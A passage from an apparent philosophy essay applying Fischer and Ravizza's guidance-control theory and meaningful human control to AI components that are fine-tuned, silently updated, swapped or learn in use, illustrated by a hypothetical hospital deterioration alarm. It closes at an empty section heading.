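# Whether a retrained or continually learning AI component remains the same mechanism for guidance control

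## Guidance control and the ways an AI component can change

In the philosophy of moral responsibility, a person has guidance control over an act when it issues from their own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. The mechanism is the process that actually leads to the act, such as ordinary deliberation. It is reasons-responsive if, roughly, it would have led the person to act differently had there been good reason to. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who set out the full theory in 1998, hold that moral responsibility requires this kind of control and no stronger kind. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) extended the theory to people who act through machines, such as weapons that select their own targets or self-driving cars.

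The AI model inside such a machine may change after it is approved. Engineers train it further, vendors correct it remotely, and owners replace it, while the people who answer for the machine stay the same. It is then unclear whether the changed model is still part of the same mechanism, and whether the earlier judgement about responsibility still holds.

### The standby intervener

The theory builds on a thought experiment that Harry Frankfurt used in 1969 to attack the principle of alternative possibilities. Robinson (2023), in *Self-Inflicted Frankfurt-Style Cases and Flickers of Freedom*, states the principle as the claim that people are responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. Fischer (2012), in *The Frankfurt-Style Cases*, retells Frankfurt's case with an election. Black, a loyal Democrat, has secretly put a chip in Jones's brain. If Jones showed any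 inclination to vote for someone other than Obama, a computer would use the chip to make him decide to vote for Obama and then do so. Jones decides on his own to vote for Obama, and the computer only monitors him. He could not have voted otherwise, yet he seems just as responsible for his vote as he would have been without the chip.

Frankfurt defends that verdict by arguing that removing the chip from the story would change neither what Jones did nor why he did it. Fischer (2012) quotes this argument at length in *Responsibility and the Actual Sequence*.

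Fischer concedes that every step of the argument is contentious. Critics pose a dilemma. If Jones's earlier states of mind do not determine his choice, he can at least begin to choose otherwise before the chip intervenes, so he still has an alternative. If they do determine it, calling Jones responsible assumes that responsibility is compatible with determinism, which is the point in dispute. Fischer replies to the first half that such beginnings are "mere flickers of freedom", too slight to make anyone responsible. He answers the second with a weaker claim, that if Jones is not responsible, the lack of an alternative is not the reason.

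Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, uses two cars to distinguish guidance control from regulative control. The first driver's car works properly, and he steers right but could have steered left. The second driver also steers right in the normal way, unaware that a fault in the steering would have turned the car right even if he had tried to go elsewhere. Both drivers have guidance control because both guide their cars. Only the first also has regulative control, the power to make the car go somewhere else.

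The part of Jones's case that matters most for changed components is the test of whether he responds to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza hold the mechanism fixed. They ask how Jones would have voted if he had had an excellent reason to vote for Romney and the deliberation that actually operated had operated then too. Presumably he would have voted for Romney. The chip is left out because it belongs to a different mechanism, which never ran. If it were included, the chip would fire and Jones would vote for Obama regardless, so he would count as no more responsive to reasons than a puppet. By "mechanism" Fischer means only, roughly, a "way" in which an act comes about. He assumes that people have intuitions about the clear cases of same and different mechanisms, but philosophers dispute how to settle the rest.

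### Receptivity, reactivity and ownership

*A Problem for Guidance Control* (Todd and Tognazzini, 2008) gives the definition of moderate reasons-responsiveness in two parts, each covering only scenarios in which the same kind of mechanism operates.

- A mechanism is regularly receptive to reasons if there are possible scenarios in which there is sufficient reason to do otherwise and the person recognises it, and if these scenarios form an understandable pattern.
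- A mechanism is weakly reactive to reasons if there is at least one possible scenario in which the person recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise and, for that reason, does otherwise.

Some of the reasons the person can recognise must be moral, but the reason they would act on can be of any sort.

The demand for a pattern comes from an example that Taylor (2016) recounts in *Remixed Responsibility*. Brown enjoys Plezu, a non-addictive drug that leaves him on the sofa for hours. If it were priced at $1,000, he would see sufficient reason not to take it. At $2,000 or $3,000, acting from the same mechanism, he would not. Brown recognises one reason, but nobody could make sense of a mind in which $1,000 is too much and $2,000 is not. A person who is regularly receptive understands that if one reason is sufficient, a stronger reason of the same kind is too.

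Suppose Brown does see $2,000 as reason enough to refrain, and takes the drug anyway. If he would have refrained at $1,000, Fischer and Ravizza hold him responsible. They require only one scenario in which he acts on a reason because they hold that "reactivity is all of a piece", meaning that whoever can act on one sufficient reason can act on any. Many critics reject this. Alfred Mele's counterexample is Fred, whose agoraphobia has kept him indoors for ten years but who would leave the house if it were on fire. Fred is responsible for staying in by this weak standard. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, is open to tightening the condition so that responding to something as extreme as a fire would no longer be enough.

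Todd and Tognazzini object to the account of receptivity. Their character Tony can recognise anyone's pain as a reason not to slap them, except for one person's, and he slaps that person to amuse a friend. His mechanism meets both parts of the definition, since Fischer and Ravizza allow some mistakes in the pattern. Yet it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he could not see. Fischer and Ravizza might answer that such an odd pattern is not understandable, but then Tony would also escape blame for slapping Jessica, whose pain he does recognise. Todd and Tognazzini propose also requiring that the person be able to recognise the reason actually present, not just reasons in general. This is a sensible addition, and it matters for machines because their errors can be as narrow as Tony's.

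Responsiveness is not enough, because someone could produce it in a victim through hypnosis or secret brain stimulation. The mechanism must also be the person's own. Fischer holds that people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for acting from that kind of mechanism, which consists largely of having certain beliefs about themselves as agents.

### Tracking and tracing

Some philosophers of mind hold that a person's thinking extends beyond the brain into the tools they use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use this idea to treat an autonomous system as part of the decision-making mechanism through which people act. They then apply the two conditions of guidance control to the people and the machine together to define "meaningful human control". The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where it stands for the principle that humans, not computers, should stay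 in control of lethal decisions and responsible for them.

Reasons-responsiveness becomes tracking, which requires the system to respond to the relevant facts of its surroundings and, in a way that people can demonstrate and verify, to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. These reasons can belong to the operator, designers, legislators or others involved with the system. They can also be bad reasons. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, the system tracks his reasons, and he is culpable for the attack.

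To make tracking precise, the two philosophers borrow part of Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Nozick wanted to explain why a true and justified belief can still fall short of knowledge. For example, a viewer might see Federer win match point at Wimbledon and switch off the television, unaware that rain has stopped play and the BBC is showing last year's final. Federer later wins this year's final too. The viewer's belief that Federer is champion is true and well supported, but the viewer would have held it even if Federer had lost. Nozick therefore requires that the belief vary with the fact, and he states this requirement in conditionals about what would be true if things were different.

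In the military version, P is the proposition that children are present at a target, A is a soldier, and M is the method or system A uses to find out whether P is true.

- If P were false, and A were to use M to find out whether P, then M would not report that children are present.
- If P were true, and A were to use M to find out whether P, then M would report that children are present.

Both conditionals include the method, M, in the "if" part. The facts vary between them and the method stays constant, just as Fischer and Ravizza vary the reasons and hold the mechanism fixed. Without that restriction, the test could not assess the instrument in use, because a different instrument might be the one that would have noticed the children. The conditionals also presuppose that one can tell what counts as M, which is easy for a soldier with one device on one afternoon.

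Good results on familiar cases do not establish tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies without fail. But it was responding to snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs in its training data, and it would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. To track the animals, it would have to classify them correctly in a great variety of possible settings, with and without snow. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that an imperfect, probabilistic system can qualify if people set a reasonable threshold of reliability for the purpose.

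For human-machine systems, the ownership condition becomes a tracing condition. Theorists of responsibility speak of tracing in cases like that of a drunk driver who is in no state to control the car when it crashes, but whose responsibility traces back to his earlier choice to drink, knowing that he would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that at least one person among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system be in a position to understand two things: what the system can do and what effects its use may have, and that others may justifiably blame him or her for those effects. The same person must meet both demands. If programmers know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the commanders' business, even thorough knowledge on their part does not satisfy the condition.

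### An alarm that changes

A hypothetical case shows how a component can change under these conditions. A hospital installs an alarm for patients whose condition is deteriorating. Every fifteen minutes the component, a neural network, takes each patient's pulse, breathing rate, blood pressure, oxygen level and laboratory results, and outputs a score between 0 and 1 for the risk of collapse in the next twelve hours. If the score passes 0.3, the surrounding software pages a nurse, who goes to the bedside. The staff want to reach deteriorating patients in time and to spare nurses too many false alarms. In January the hospital certifies the alarm. The medical director studies the test results, learns where the alarm is weak, and signs a statement that it is fit for the wards and that she is accountable for its use. By assumption, the alarm meets both the tracking and the tracing condition in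 January.

In March the hospital fine-tunes the network on its own records. A neural network turns input into output by a long series of multiplications and additions, and its weights are the numbers that determine the result. In training, a program compares the network's output with the right answer on many examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Fine-tuning continues this process from the network's existing weights. The layout stays the same and each weight may move only slightly, but many slight shifts can add up to a different score for a particular patient. Suppose that doctors at this hospital order a certain blood test mainly when they already fear an infection. The fine-tuned network's score may then rise simply because the test was ordered, much as the wolf classifier's answer depended on the snow, and stay low for a patient nobody has worried about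 yet.

In May the vendor, which runs the network on its own servers, makes a silent update. An update is silent if the users aren't told about it, and the change could be anything from new weights to one corrected line of code. The users' ignorance of the change matters even if it is an improvement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention a cockpit gauge that always shows ten per cent more fuel than there is. A crew who know about the error can still use the gauge to track the fuel, but a new crew who haven't been told cannot. A silent update can cause the same failure by changing the device while its users stay the same. If the nurses have learned that pages about patients fresh from surgery are usually false, and the vendor fixes that fault without telling them, they will go on discounting pages that are now correct.

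In September, the hospital does a version swap, replacing the network with another model that has a different number of weights in a different arrangement. No weight in the new network corresponds to a weight in the old one. The role stays the same, with the same wards, inputs and pagers. The threshold also stays at 0.3, although a score of 0.3 from the new model may not indicate the same risk.

The alarm does not learn on the wards. If it used online learning, a program would adjust its weights during use, for instance whenever a patient's outcome became known, and there might be no date when one version ended and the next began. Two wards that started with identical alarms in January could have different ones by summer.

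People can also change what a component does without training it. If it contains a language model, editing a sentence in its standing instructions can change its answers. If it draws on stored notes or earlier cases, its answers can change as that memory grows. Engineers may run the arithmetic at lower numerical precision to save time or money, so that a score of 0.3001 comes out as 0.2999 and no page is sent. (If they also store the weights in rounded form, the weights change slightly, though not through training.) The surrounding software may start treating a missing breathing rate as normal instead of carrying forward the last measurement. An inspector who compared only the weights would miss most of these changes.

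### Why certification raises the question

By October the hospital has had either four alarms or one alarm in four states, but only one certificate. The difference would not come up in most judgements of responsibility. Fischer and Ravizza start from an act that has taken place, take the process that led to it on that occasion, and compare what happened with what would have happened had the reasons been different. Certification reverses this order, since the medical director judges in January how the alarm would respond to patients who have not yet arrived, and the hospital relies on her judgement in October. Her test results support conditionals about the M of January. They bear on a patient in October only on the further premise that the M now running is the same one, or at least is the same in the respects that the tests examined.

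Tracing needs this premise as well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss pilots who must defer to a collision-avoidance system in a split second. A pilot has a duty to check beforehand, or have others check for him, whether the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do. If he neglects this and later finds that it won't, his responsibility traces back to the neglect. If the fault lies with engineers or inspectors he reasonably relied on, responsibility may trace back to them. The January certificate is a check of this kind, made on behalf of every nurse who will carry a pager.

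Suppose that one night in October a patient's breathing fails and the alarm doesn't page anyone. The director understood the alarm she examined and accepted responsibility for it. Her acceptance covers the alarm on the ward that night if it is the same mechanism. If it is a different one, the staff who ran the fine-tuning, the vendor, or whoever approved the replacement may have taken responsibility for it since. If nobody has, the hospital has been running a system outside meaningful human control, even though the certificate on file is valid.

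## What would make it the same mechanism: the philosophical arguments

The hospital's alarm raises two questions about sameness. The first concerns sameness across circumstances on a single date. Suppose investigators want to know whether the alarm that stayed silent that night in October was responsive to reasons. They imagine the same night with different facts, such as a steeper fall in the patient's oxygen, and ask whether the alarm would then have paged a nurse. This comparison works only if the imagined alarm is the same as the real one. The second question concerns sameness over time, from one date to another. The hospital relies on this kind of sameness whenever it uses January's test results or the director's signature in October.

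### Whether the present mechanism is enough

Someone might argue that sameness over time never matters for responsibility. To judge the alarm's silence in October, one can examine the alarm as it was in October. Its condition in January seems irrelevant, just as a driver's eyesight ten years ago is irrelevant to whether he could see a red light today. The definitions of receptivity and reactivity that Todd and Tognazzini set out fit this argument, since they mention no earlier dates and a mechanism that existed for one second could satisfy them.

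The argument is right that a judgement about one night is logically independent of the alarm's history, but the evidence for that judgement usually depends on it. Engineers can't observe what the alarm would have done that night in different circumstances, so they have to run it on other cases, which takes time. Tests run in November bear on October only if they use the software that was running in October. A hospital that kept an exact copy can make sure of this. If the vendor ran the network on its own servers and has since overwritten it, the mechanism that operated is gone, and investigators have to rely on tests of earlier or later versions.

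Nor does the argument help with certification or ownership, since both look ahead to what a mechanism will do later.

### The "intuitively natural" mechanism

In their 1998 book, as quoted by Taylor, Fischer and Ravizza presuppose that "for each act, there is an intuitively natural mechanism" to use in assessing guidance control. They give no general criterion for telling one mechanism from another. Fischer conceded in 2000 that "one has to say something about mechanism-individuation" (what makes mechanisms the same or different), because much of the theory depends on holding a mechanism fixed.

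R. Jay Wallace objects that it is hard to say which mechanism operates in a given act, and looks instead at a person's general powers of self-control. Taylor replies that a hypnotised person may still have those powers without using them. Wallace must then explain why unused powers excuse the hypnotised person when determinism excuses nobody. The hospital has a similar reason to care about the process that actually ran. Its staff may be very good at noticing deteriorating patients in general, but that doesn't settle whether the October alarm was good at noticing them.

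The definitions require the same *kind* of mechanism, so the alarm in the imagined night doesn't have to be the very same object. Two wards with identical alarms can have the same kind of mechanism, and tests on a laboratory copy can count as evidence about the copy on the ward.

But one can describe a kind broadly or narrowly, and the verdict may depend on the description. Suppose the vendor's silent update in May was a one-line change that makes the software fill in a normal value when the breathing rate is missing. On the October night, the patient's sensor had slipped off. If the mechanism is only the network, investigators can ask whether it would have responded to the true breathing rate, and it would have. If the mechanism includes the software that fills the gaps, they must hold that software fixed too, and then the component treats the patient's breathing as normal, however bad it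 becomes, as long as the sensor is off. The broader description is the right one here, because whether a nurse gets a page depends on the software as much as on the network. The reason for choosing it is what the alarm is for, not an intuition about which mechanism is natural.

Investigators must also describe the mechanism without including the act itself. Otherwise the alarm is responsive or unresponsive by definition, and there is nothing left to test. If they define the mechanism as "the process that ends with no page", the alarm is unresponsive, because no page follows in any scenario where that process operates. Defining it as "the process that pages whenever a patient deteriorates" would make the alarm responsive in the same way.

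Fischer and Ravizza also hold fixed some things outside the person's head, which matters if the theory is to cover machines. Fischer defends their verdicts on two cases about John, who sees a child drowning and walks on. In one case, sharks in the water would have eaten John if he had jumped in. In the other, a man keeps the sharks in a pen and would release them only if John jumped. Fischer and Ravizza hold John responsible for not saving the child only when the sharks are in the pen. In that case they hold the actual conditions fixed and ignore the release, which never happened. Ginet, a critic of their account, sees no difference in John's control between the two cases.

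If their verdicts are right, the same distinction applies to updates. Suppose the vendor would have installed a less sensitive network if the alarm had started paging too often, but the alarm never did. Investigators can ignore this plan, as they ignore the release of the sharks. But they must hold fixed any update that the vendor did install.

Fischer's general method is to account for the clear cases with natural principles and accept some jarring results elsewhere, because responsibility is "messy around the edges". That is reasonable for a theory of human responsibility but less helpful to a hospital, since most updates fall between the clear cases of an untouched machine and one replaced with something completely different.

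### McKenna's objection and Ginet's alternative

In a 2001 review of Fischer and Ravizza's book, Michael McKenna objected to defining a mechanism by its physical details, an obvious alternative to relying on intuition. As Taylor reports the objection, a mechanism defined by the brain's microscopic properties could not plausibly be held fixed. If Jones noticed an excellent reason to vote for Romney, different neurons would fire, and by this definition a different mechanism would be operating. The test could therefore never compare one mechanism's responses to different reasons.

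Taylor answers that reasons-responsiveness is a large-scale property, which nobody could reduce to microscopic properties without losing most of its meaning. She therefore finds the intuitive approach more plausible. This is a good answer to the proposal that a mechanism is its microscopic details, but it doesn't supply another criterion, so the hard cases remain unresolved.

In one respect, it is easier to identify what stays the same in the alarm than in a brain. A neural network's weights are separate from the numbers it computes when it processes a patient's readings. An engineer can feed in one patient's readings, then another's, and check that no weight has changed. The weights are a detailed physical record of what training produced, and an engineer can hold them exactly fixed while the reasons vary. Nobody can separate the lasting parts of a brain from its passing activity so clearly,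 because noticing and remembering something may alter the connections that shape later thoughts.

The answer is only partial because the electrical state of the chip still differs from patient to patient. Only the part that the engineer has chosen to treat as lasting stays fixed. The surrounding software may have lasting parts too, such as the last breathing rate it recorded, and investigators have to decide whether these belong to the mechanism or to the circumstances. If the component learns in use, the mechanism can no longer be separated from its circumstances in this way. Frozen weights also establish only that the network stays the same while it processes, say, a thousand patients, not that it is the same network as the one from January.

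Ginet (2006), in *Working with Fischer and Ravizza's Account of Moral Responsibility*, wanted to revise the account so that even someone who thinks responsibility requires alternatives could accept it. One of his proposals was to refer to the agent instead of the mechanism. As Fischer quotes him, we should consider "the agent as he actually was", with all his actual dispositions. With those dispositions, Jones would have recognised and acted on a suitable range of reasons to do otherwise, so the account can ignore the idle chip without referring to mechanisms.

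Fischer calls Ginet's suggestion very nice and is open to it. He compares Frankfurt's cases with objects whose dispositions would change in odd ways. For example, a sugar lump is soluble even if a bystander would coat it in wax as soon as anyone moved it towards water. Both he and Ginet want to describe the thing as it is before the bystander interferes. But Fischer worries that Ginet's version brings back the same difficulty, because we can't separate the real Jones from the Jones whom the chip would have produced unless we know what kind of thing the real one is.

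Fischer's worry is justified, as the alarm example shows. To describe "the system as it actually was" on the October night, investigators would have to decide whether to include the slipped sensor, the filled-in value or the nurse's habit of ignoring certain pages. If they included all the system's dispositions, they would fix its response to every possible patient. A system that responded differently to even one patient would then not count as the same, which is far too strict a standard for comparing one month with another.

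A time-travel case also gives a reason to hold fixed less than the whole agent. Cyr and Tognazzini's *What Time Travel Teaches Us About Moral Responsibility* discusses the case, which is adapted from Yishai Cohen. In Zoe's world, people can kill by willing a death, and victims can save themselves by willing to live. Zoe travels back twenty years and wills the death of her younger self, who saves herself. There is no possible scenario in which the younger Zoe lets this attacker kill her, because then there would have been no older Zoe to attack. Cohen concludes that the younger Zoe isn't responsive to reasons on Fischer and Ravizza's account. Yet she would be if the attacker were an unrelated traveller called Amy, even though nothing inside the younger Zoe would be different.

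Cyr and Tognazzini reply that Cohen holds too much fixed. The younger Zoe's kind of mechanism could, in other circumstances, lead her to sacrifice herself, for instance to an enemy soldier for the good of her community. The test requires only that this kind of mechanism operate in the imagined scenario, so everything else about her situation may differ. Likewise, investigators who imagine the October patient with lower oxygen can also change the illness, the other readings and the nurse's evening, as long as they keep the component and the way it works.

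### Six criteria applied to the alarm

If a criterion for sameness over time is too strict, the hospital throws away good evidence after a trivial change, and if it is too loose, the hospital relies on evidence about an alarm that no longer exists. The table applies six candidate criteria to the changes in the hospital's alarm, comparing each new version with the one before it and assuming that the May update changed only the line of code for missing breathing rates.

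| Criterion | Fine-tuning in March | Changed line of code in May | Version swap in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights | Different | Same | Different |
| Same design and training method | Same | Same | Different |
| Same outputs | Different | Different | Different |
| Same responsiveness profile | Depends on how finely one describes reasons | Depends on how finely one describes reasons | Depends on how finely one describes reasons |
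| Same internal computation | Unknown without experiments | Same within the network | Unknown without experiments |
| Same role | Same | Same | Same |

**Weights** are the easiest to check, because a program can compare two files in seconds, but requiring identical weights is too strict. Changing one weight would make the alarm a different mechanism, even if the change were too small to affect a single page. So would reordering the units in a layer of the network together with their weights, which moves most of the numbers but leaves every patient's score the same apart from rounding.

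It is also too loose. The May update left every weight unchanged and still contributed to the silence in October. Cohen's argument about Zoe uses the principle that responsiveness depends only on an agent's intrinsic properties. The principle sounds right for people, since events across town shouldn't affect whether someone can recognise a reason. Cyr and Tognazzini grant it for the sake of argument, but they criticise Cohen's support for it. Cohen points out that being a mile from a post office makes no difference to responsiveness, but it doesn't follow that no external property does. For the network inside an alarm, some plainly do, because the code that prepares its inputs and the threshold for paging lie outside the network and both affect which patients get help.

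**Design and training method** are too loose a criterion. The same method, applied to different records, can produce an alarm that responds to failing breathing or one that responds to a doctor's decision to order a test. Evidence about a method is still useful because it supports the claim that the method usually produces good alarms. January's tests supported the more specific claim that this alarm was good and had certain weaknesses.

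If **outputs** match on every possible input, any result from January would also hold in October, however different the internal workings. But nobody could check this, since even ten inputs with a hundred possible values each have 10²⁰ combinations. In practice engineers compare outputs on a sample, and two classifiers can agree on every photograph in a sample of wolves in snow and huskies on grass but disagree about huskies in snow. Jones's deliberation and the chip in his brain would likewise produce the same vote by very different means.

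Requiring identical outputs is also too strict. If a new version is better at recognising one rare condition and otherwise unchanged, nearly all the January evidence still applies. The hospital must decide which changes in output matter. If the new version raises a patient's score from 0.41 to 0.44, the same nurse still goes to the same bedside, but raising a score from 0.29 to 0.31 triggers a page that the old version would not have sent.

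**The responsiveness profile** seems a better candidate, because guidance control depends on which reasons a mechanism recognises and acts on. For the alarm, these are facts that count in favour of sending a nurse, such as falling oxygen or slow breathing. It is hard to decide how finely to describe these reasons. If the hospital checks only whether the alarm is still moderately reasons-responsive overall, an alarm that no longer recognises painkiller overdoses could pass as the same mechanism, since it still recognises most other emergencies. If the hospital instead lists every possible patient separately, the profile becomes almost the same as the alarm's outputs.

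Grouping reasons by type is a natural compromise. Todd and Tognazzini consider repairing Fischer and Ravizza's theory with a similar idea, that anyone who can recognise one reason of a type can recognise all reasons of that type. If a friend admits he was wrong to break his promise to Jim, it is hard to believe that he can't see what was wrong with breaking a promise to Jill. They find this appealing, but it doesn't save the theory, because a person might be blind to a whole type of reason and still meet the conditions for guidance control. The assumption is even weaker for machines, because a network might respond to low oxygen when one brand of sensor reports it and miss it when another does, even though a nurse would see a single type of reason. The hospital can choose types that make sense to nurses, but it has to test whether the network's responses fit them.

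**Internal computation** is the only criterion that gives a reason to expect two versions to agree on patients nobody has tested. Two networks with different weights might both calculate how fast a patient's breathing is slowing and compare the result with the patient's age. If that calculation explains January's results and the network still performs it in October, the results probably still apply. But whether two calculations count as the same again depends on the level of description, since both networks estimate a trend but every multiplication is different. Finding out which calculations a network performs also takes experiments on its internals, not just a comparison of the files.

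**Role** is the loosest criterion. If the hospital replaced the network with a program that paged nurses at random, the program would fill the same role, with the same wards, inputs and pagers. Role may help decide who is responsible for having an alarm at all, but it is no evidence of what the alarm will do.

### Circularity in the responsiveness profile

Using the profile to define the mechanism has a deeper problem. Suppose that two mechanisms are the same only if they have the same profile. The alarm was moderately reasons-responsive in January but no longer is by October, so its profile has changed, and by this definition it is a different mechanism. The same reasoning applies to every mechanism, so it would be false by definition to say that any mechanism, including the alarm, had lost its responsiveness.

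The definition also makes the original test circular. Investigators discover a mechanism's profile by looking at how it responds in scenarios where the same mechanism operates. To pick out those scenarios, they must know what makes it the same mechanism. If the answer is its profile, they must know the profile before they can discover it.

A defender could accept that mechanisms never lose their responsiveness. Fischer and Ravizza's treatment of the drunk driver is similar. In the passage Taylor quotes, they say that he acts at the later time from a mechanism that isn't reasons-responsive, rather than describing him as acting from his usual mechanism in a worse condition. It may be harmless to say that drink switches a person from one mechanism to another.

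This is a problem for the hospital. January's tests are valuable because they can spare the staff from testing everything again. Under the profile definition, the staff could apply those results in October only after showing that the profile hadn't changed. To show that, they would have to measure the October profile, and then they would no longer need the January results. The hospital needed sameness over time so that it could rely on earlier tests, and the definition, even if consistent, doesn't make that possible.

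Cyr and Tognazzini hold that a mechanism's actual responsiveness explains what it would do in other scenarios. Facts about those scenarios are reasons to believe that the mechanism is responsive, but they don't explain why it is, just as a fever is evidence of the infection that causes it. If they are right, a profile is better used as evidence about a mechanism than as its definition. A sample of responses can then reveal something about the process that produced them, and engineers can combine it with what they know about the change, such as which line of code the vendor edited. This avoids the circle but brings back the question of which underlying process to count as the same.

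Even a perfect match of profiles would not fully settle responsibility. Fischer and Ravizza (2000) argue in *Replies* that responsibility also depends on how a profile came about. If two drivers are equally drunk and unresponsive, the one who chose to drink is responsible for what follows, while the one who was forced to drink is not. Michael Bratman objected that such cases show only that history matters when responsiveness is missing. Fischer and Ravizza grant that the cases aren't decisive, but they think it would be odd if history mattered only for unresponsive people.

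The same point distinguishes the hospital's two uses of sameness over time. If an intruder secretly replaced the network with one that gives the same output for every possible input, all the January test results would still be correct, but it would not follow that the director had accepted responsibility for the intruder's network. So a criterion that is good enough for reusing evidence may not be good enough for ownership.

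### Many small changes

So far each change has had its own date and description. A vendor may instead send frequent updates, each too small to seem important. Suppose the hospital accepts any update that changes the previous version's decision to page in at most 0.5% of a fixed set of test cases. After twenty such updates, the alarm may disagree with the January version in up to 10% of those cases.

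To see why, call the January version f₀ and the version after twenty updates f₂₀. Let d(f, g) be the share of test cases in which versions f and g make different decisions. If f₀ and f₂₀ disagree about a patient, at least one of the updates must have changed the decision for that patient. So the total disagreement can't be larger than the sum of the separate changes:

d(f₀, f₂₀) ≤ d(f₀, f₁) + d(f₁, f₂) + … + d(f₁₉, f₂₀) ≤ 20 × 0.5% = 10%

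With 10,000 test cases, each update can change 50 decisions. After twenty updates, the alarm would disagree with the original on 1,000 cases, or 10%, if every update affected different patients. It could also make exactly the same decisions as the original, if later updates undid earlier ones. If each update changed the decision for a random 0.5% of cases, the expected disagreement would be about 9.1%, because a few cases would change and then change back.

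This is a problem for any definition of sameness as a small difference. Sameness is transitive, meaning that if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. "Differs in at most 0.5% of cases" fails this test because two differences within that limit can add up to one that exceeds it. If every small update leaves the mechanism the same, then the alarm is still the January mechanism after twenty updates, or two thousand, however differently it behaves. Otherwise, some small update must have turned it into a different mechanism, though there may be nothing special about that update.

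One way to restore transitivity is to count two versions as the same mechanism if a chain of small changes connects them. People think of a river in roughly this way, or of a ship whose planks have all been replaced. But such a chain doesn't guarantee that evidence about an earlier version applies to a later one, just as there is good reason to check a ship's planks even if it is the same ship that passed inspection forty years ago.

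Comparing every update with the January version is more useful than comparing it with its immediate predecessor. The hospital could then require that the total disagreement never exceed, say, 2%. Two later versions might each meet that limit and still differ from each other in as many as 4% of cases, so this doesn't define sameness either. But it does show how far the current alarm has moved from the one the director examined, which is a more practical question. Somebody has to choose the limit, because it can't be derived from a philosophical argument about mechanisms.

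A small percentage of changed decisions can also include the most important ones. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 test cases are patients about to collapse, and that the January alarm pages a nurse for all of them. If each of two updates stops the pages for a different 50 of these patients, both updates meet the 0.5% limit. Together they change 1% of decisions, which is within the 2% limit, but the alarm now misses every patient it was installed to find. A version swap that changed 5% of decisions, all by adding unnecessary pages, would do far less harm. So the hospital needs to know which patients the changes affect, and it can't learn this from the number of changes or from how suddenly a version is replaced.

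### Which results carry over

The hospital can decide which of January's results still apply without settling whether the October alarm is the same mechanism as the January one. For each group of patients, it can ask whether the change gives any reason to doubt the results. Suppose the May update were the only change since January. It affects patients whose breathing rate is missing, so January's results would still apply to patients with complete readings. The hospital would need to retest the alarm only on the others, which it could do in an afternoon.

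This works because the staff can read the line of code and work out which patients it affects, provided the vendor tells them about the update. It is much harder after fine-tuning, because the staff can't tell from the new weights which patients will get a different score. They know which records they used, and may guess that the scores for infections have changed most. To check this, and to find out whether the alarm has also become worse at detecting conditions that hardly appear in those records, they have to run the new version on both kinds of case.

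## Components that learn while in use: what should be held fixed

The hospital's alarm changes only when an engineer changes it, so it has a definite state between one change and the next. Suppose the hospital also buys a second alarm, which keeps learning on the ward. The second alarm's network is frozen, meaning that its weights never change, and only its threshold learns. It pages a nurse when a patient's score reaches the threshold, which is 0.60 at certification. Each time a nurse dismisses a page as unnecessary, the software raises the threshold by 0.01, and nothing ever lowers it. After n dismissals the threshold is

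t(n) = 0.60 + 0.01n

so after 30 dismissals it is 0.90. One night in October a patient scores 0.80 and no page goes out, although the same score would have set off the alarm in January.

To test whether the alarm was responsive to reasons, investigators will try to hold the mechanism fixed and vary the reasons. But reasons have affected this alarm in two ways. The patient's condition produced tonight's score, and the conditions of earlier patients helped to produce tonight's threshold. If those earlier patients had been different, a different alarm would have been running. The verdict therefore depends on what the investigators choose to hold fixed.

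| Held fixed | Varied | After 30 dismissals | After 40 dismissals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present settings | Tonight's patient | Pages at 0.95 but not at 0.80 | Never pages |
| Learning rule | Earlier dismissals | Would have paged at 0.80 after 20 dismissals or fewer | Same as after 30 |
| Learning rule and the staff who teach it | What the staff met on earlier nights | Depends on why they dismissed pages | Depends on why they dismissed pages |

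### The present settings

If investigators hold the threshold at 0.90, the alarm easily passes Fischer and Ravizza's test. A patient scoring 0.95 would have set it off, and the pattern is understandable because any higher score would have done so too. This result is weak because the alarm is built so that it acts on 0.95 but cannot act on 0.80, which makes their assumption that reactivity is "all of a piece" false in this case. The hospital should ask whether the alarm responds to patients as ill as the one it missed, and with the present settings fixed, it does not.

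The case for this choice is that it describes what happened. When the patient scored 0.80, the software only compared that score with its threshold of 0.90 and sent no page. The learning rule had run on earlier nights, when nurses dismissed pages. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven stress that Fischer and Ravizza use imagined scenarios only to discover whether the actual mechanism has "some actually operative dispositional feature". The software had a disposition to page at 0.80 in January but had lost it by October.

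One drawback is that the present settings last only until the next dismissal. That hardly matters for this alarm, because anyone can read the new threshold and work out which patients it affects. But if every weight in the network changed after each dismissal, an afternoon test might no longer describe the alarm that night. The verdict also doesn't cover whether the threshold should be 0.90, and it would be the same whether nurses silenced 30 pages because the patients were healthy or because they wanted to get through their paperwork.

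### The learning rule

Only the rule behind the threshold stayed the same from January to October, which makes it an attractive candidate for the mechanism. The medical director could have read it in a minute before she signed. If investigators hold the rule fixed and imagine 20 dismissals or fewer, the threshold is at most 0.80 and the alarm pages for tonight's patient.

Past dismissals can also be relevant to this patient. The threshold rises from 0.80 to 0.90 only after nurses dismiss ten pages, each for a patient who scored at least 0.80. If ten such patients turned out to be well, a score of 0.80 is weaker evidence of danger than it seemed in January.

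Even so, holding the learning rule fixed is the wrong way to judge the alarm's silence. The test is supposed to vary the reasons for going to tonight's patient, but the patient's breathing is just as bad in the imagined history as in the real one. The alarm would also count as responsive however bad it became, because a history with fewer dismissals is possible. After 40 dismissals, for example, the threshold is 1.00 and scores always stay below 1, so the alarm can't page for anyone.

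The rule is more useful for judging instead whether anyone should have let the alarm learn this way. Correct pages have no effect under the rule, so 30 dismissals among 3,000 pages change the alarm as much as 30 among 31. The director could have worked out in January that the alarm would eventually fall silent. If she didn't check, responsibility for the missed patient may trace back to her.

### The rule and the staff

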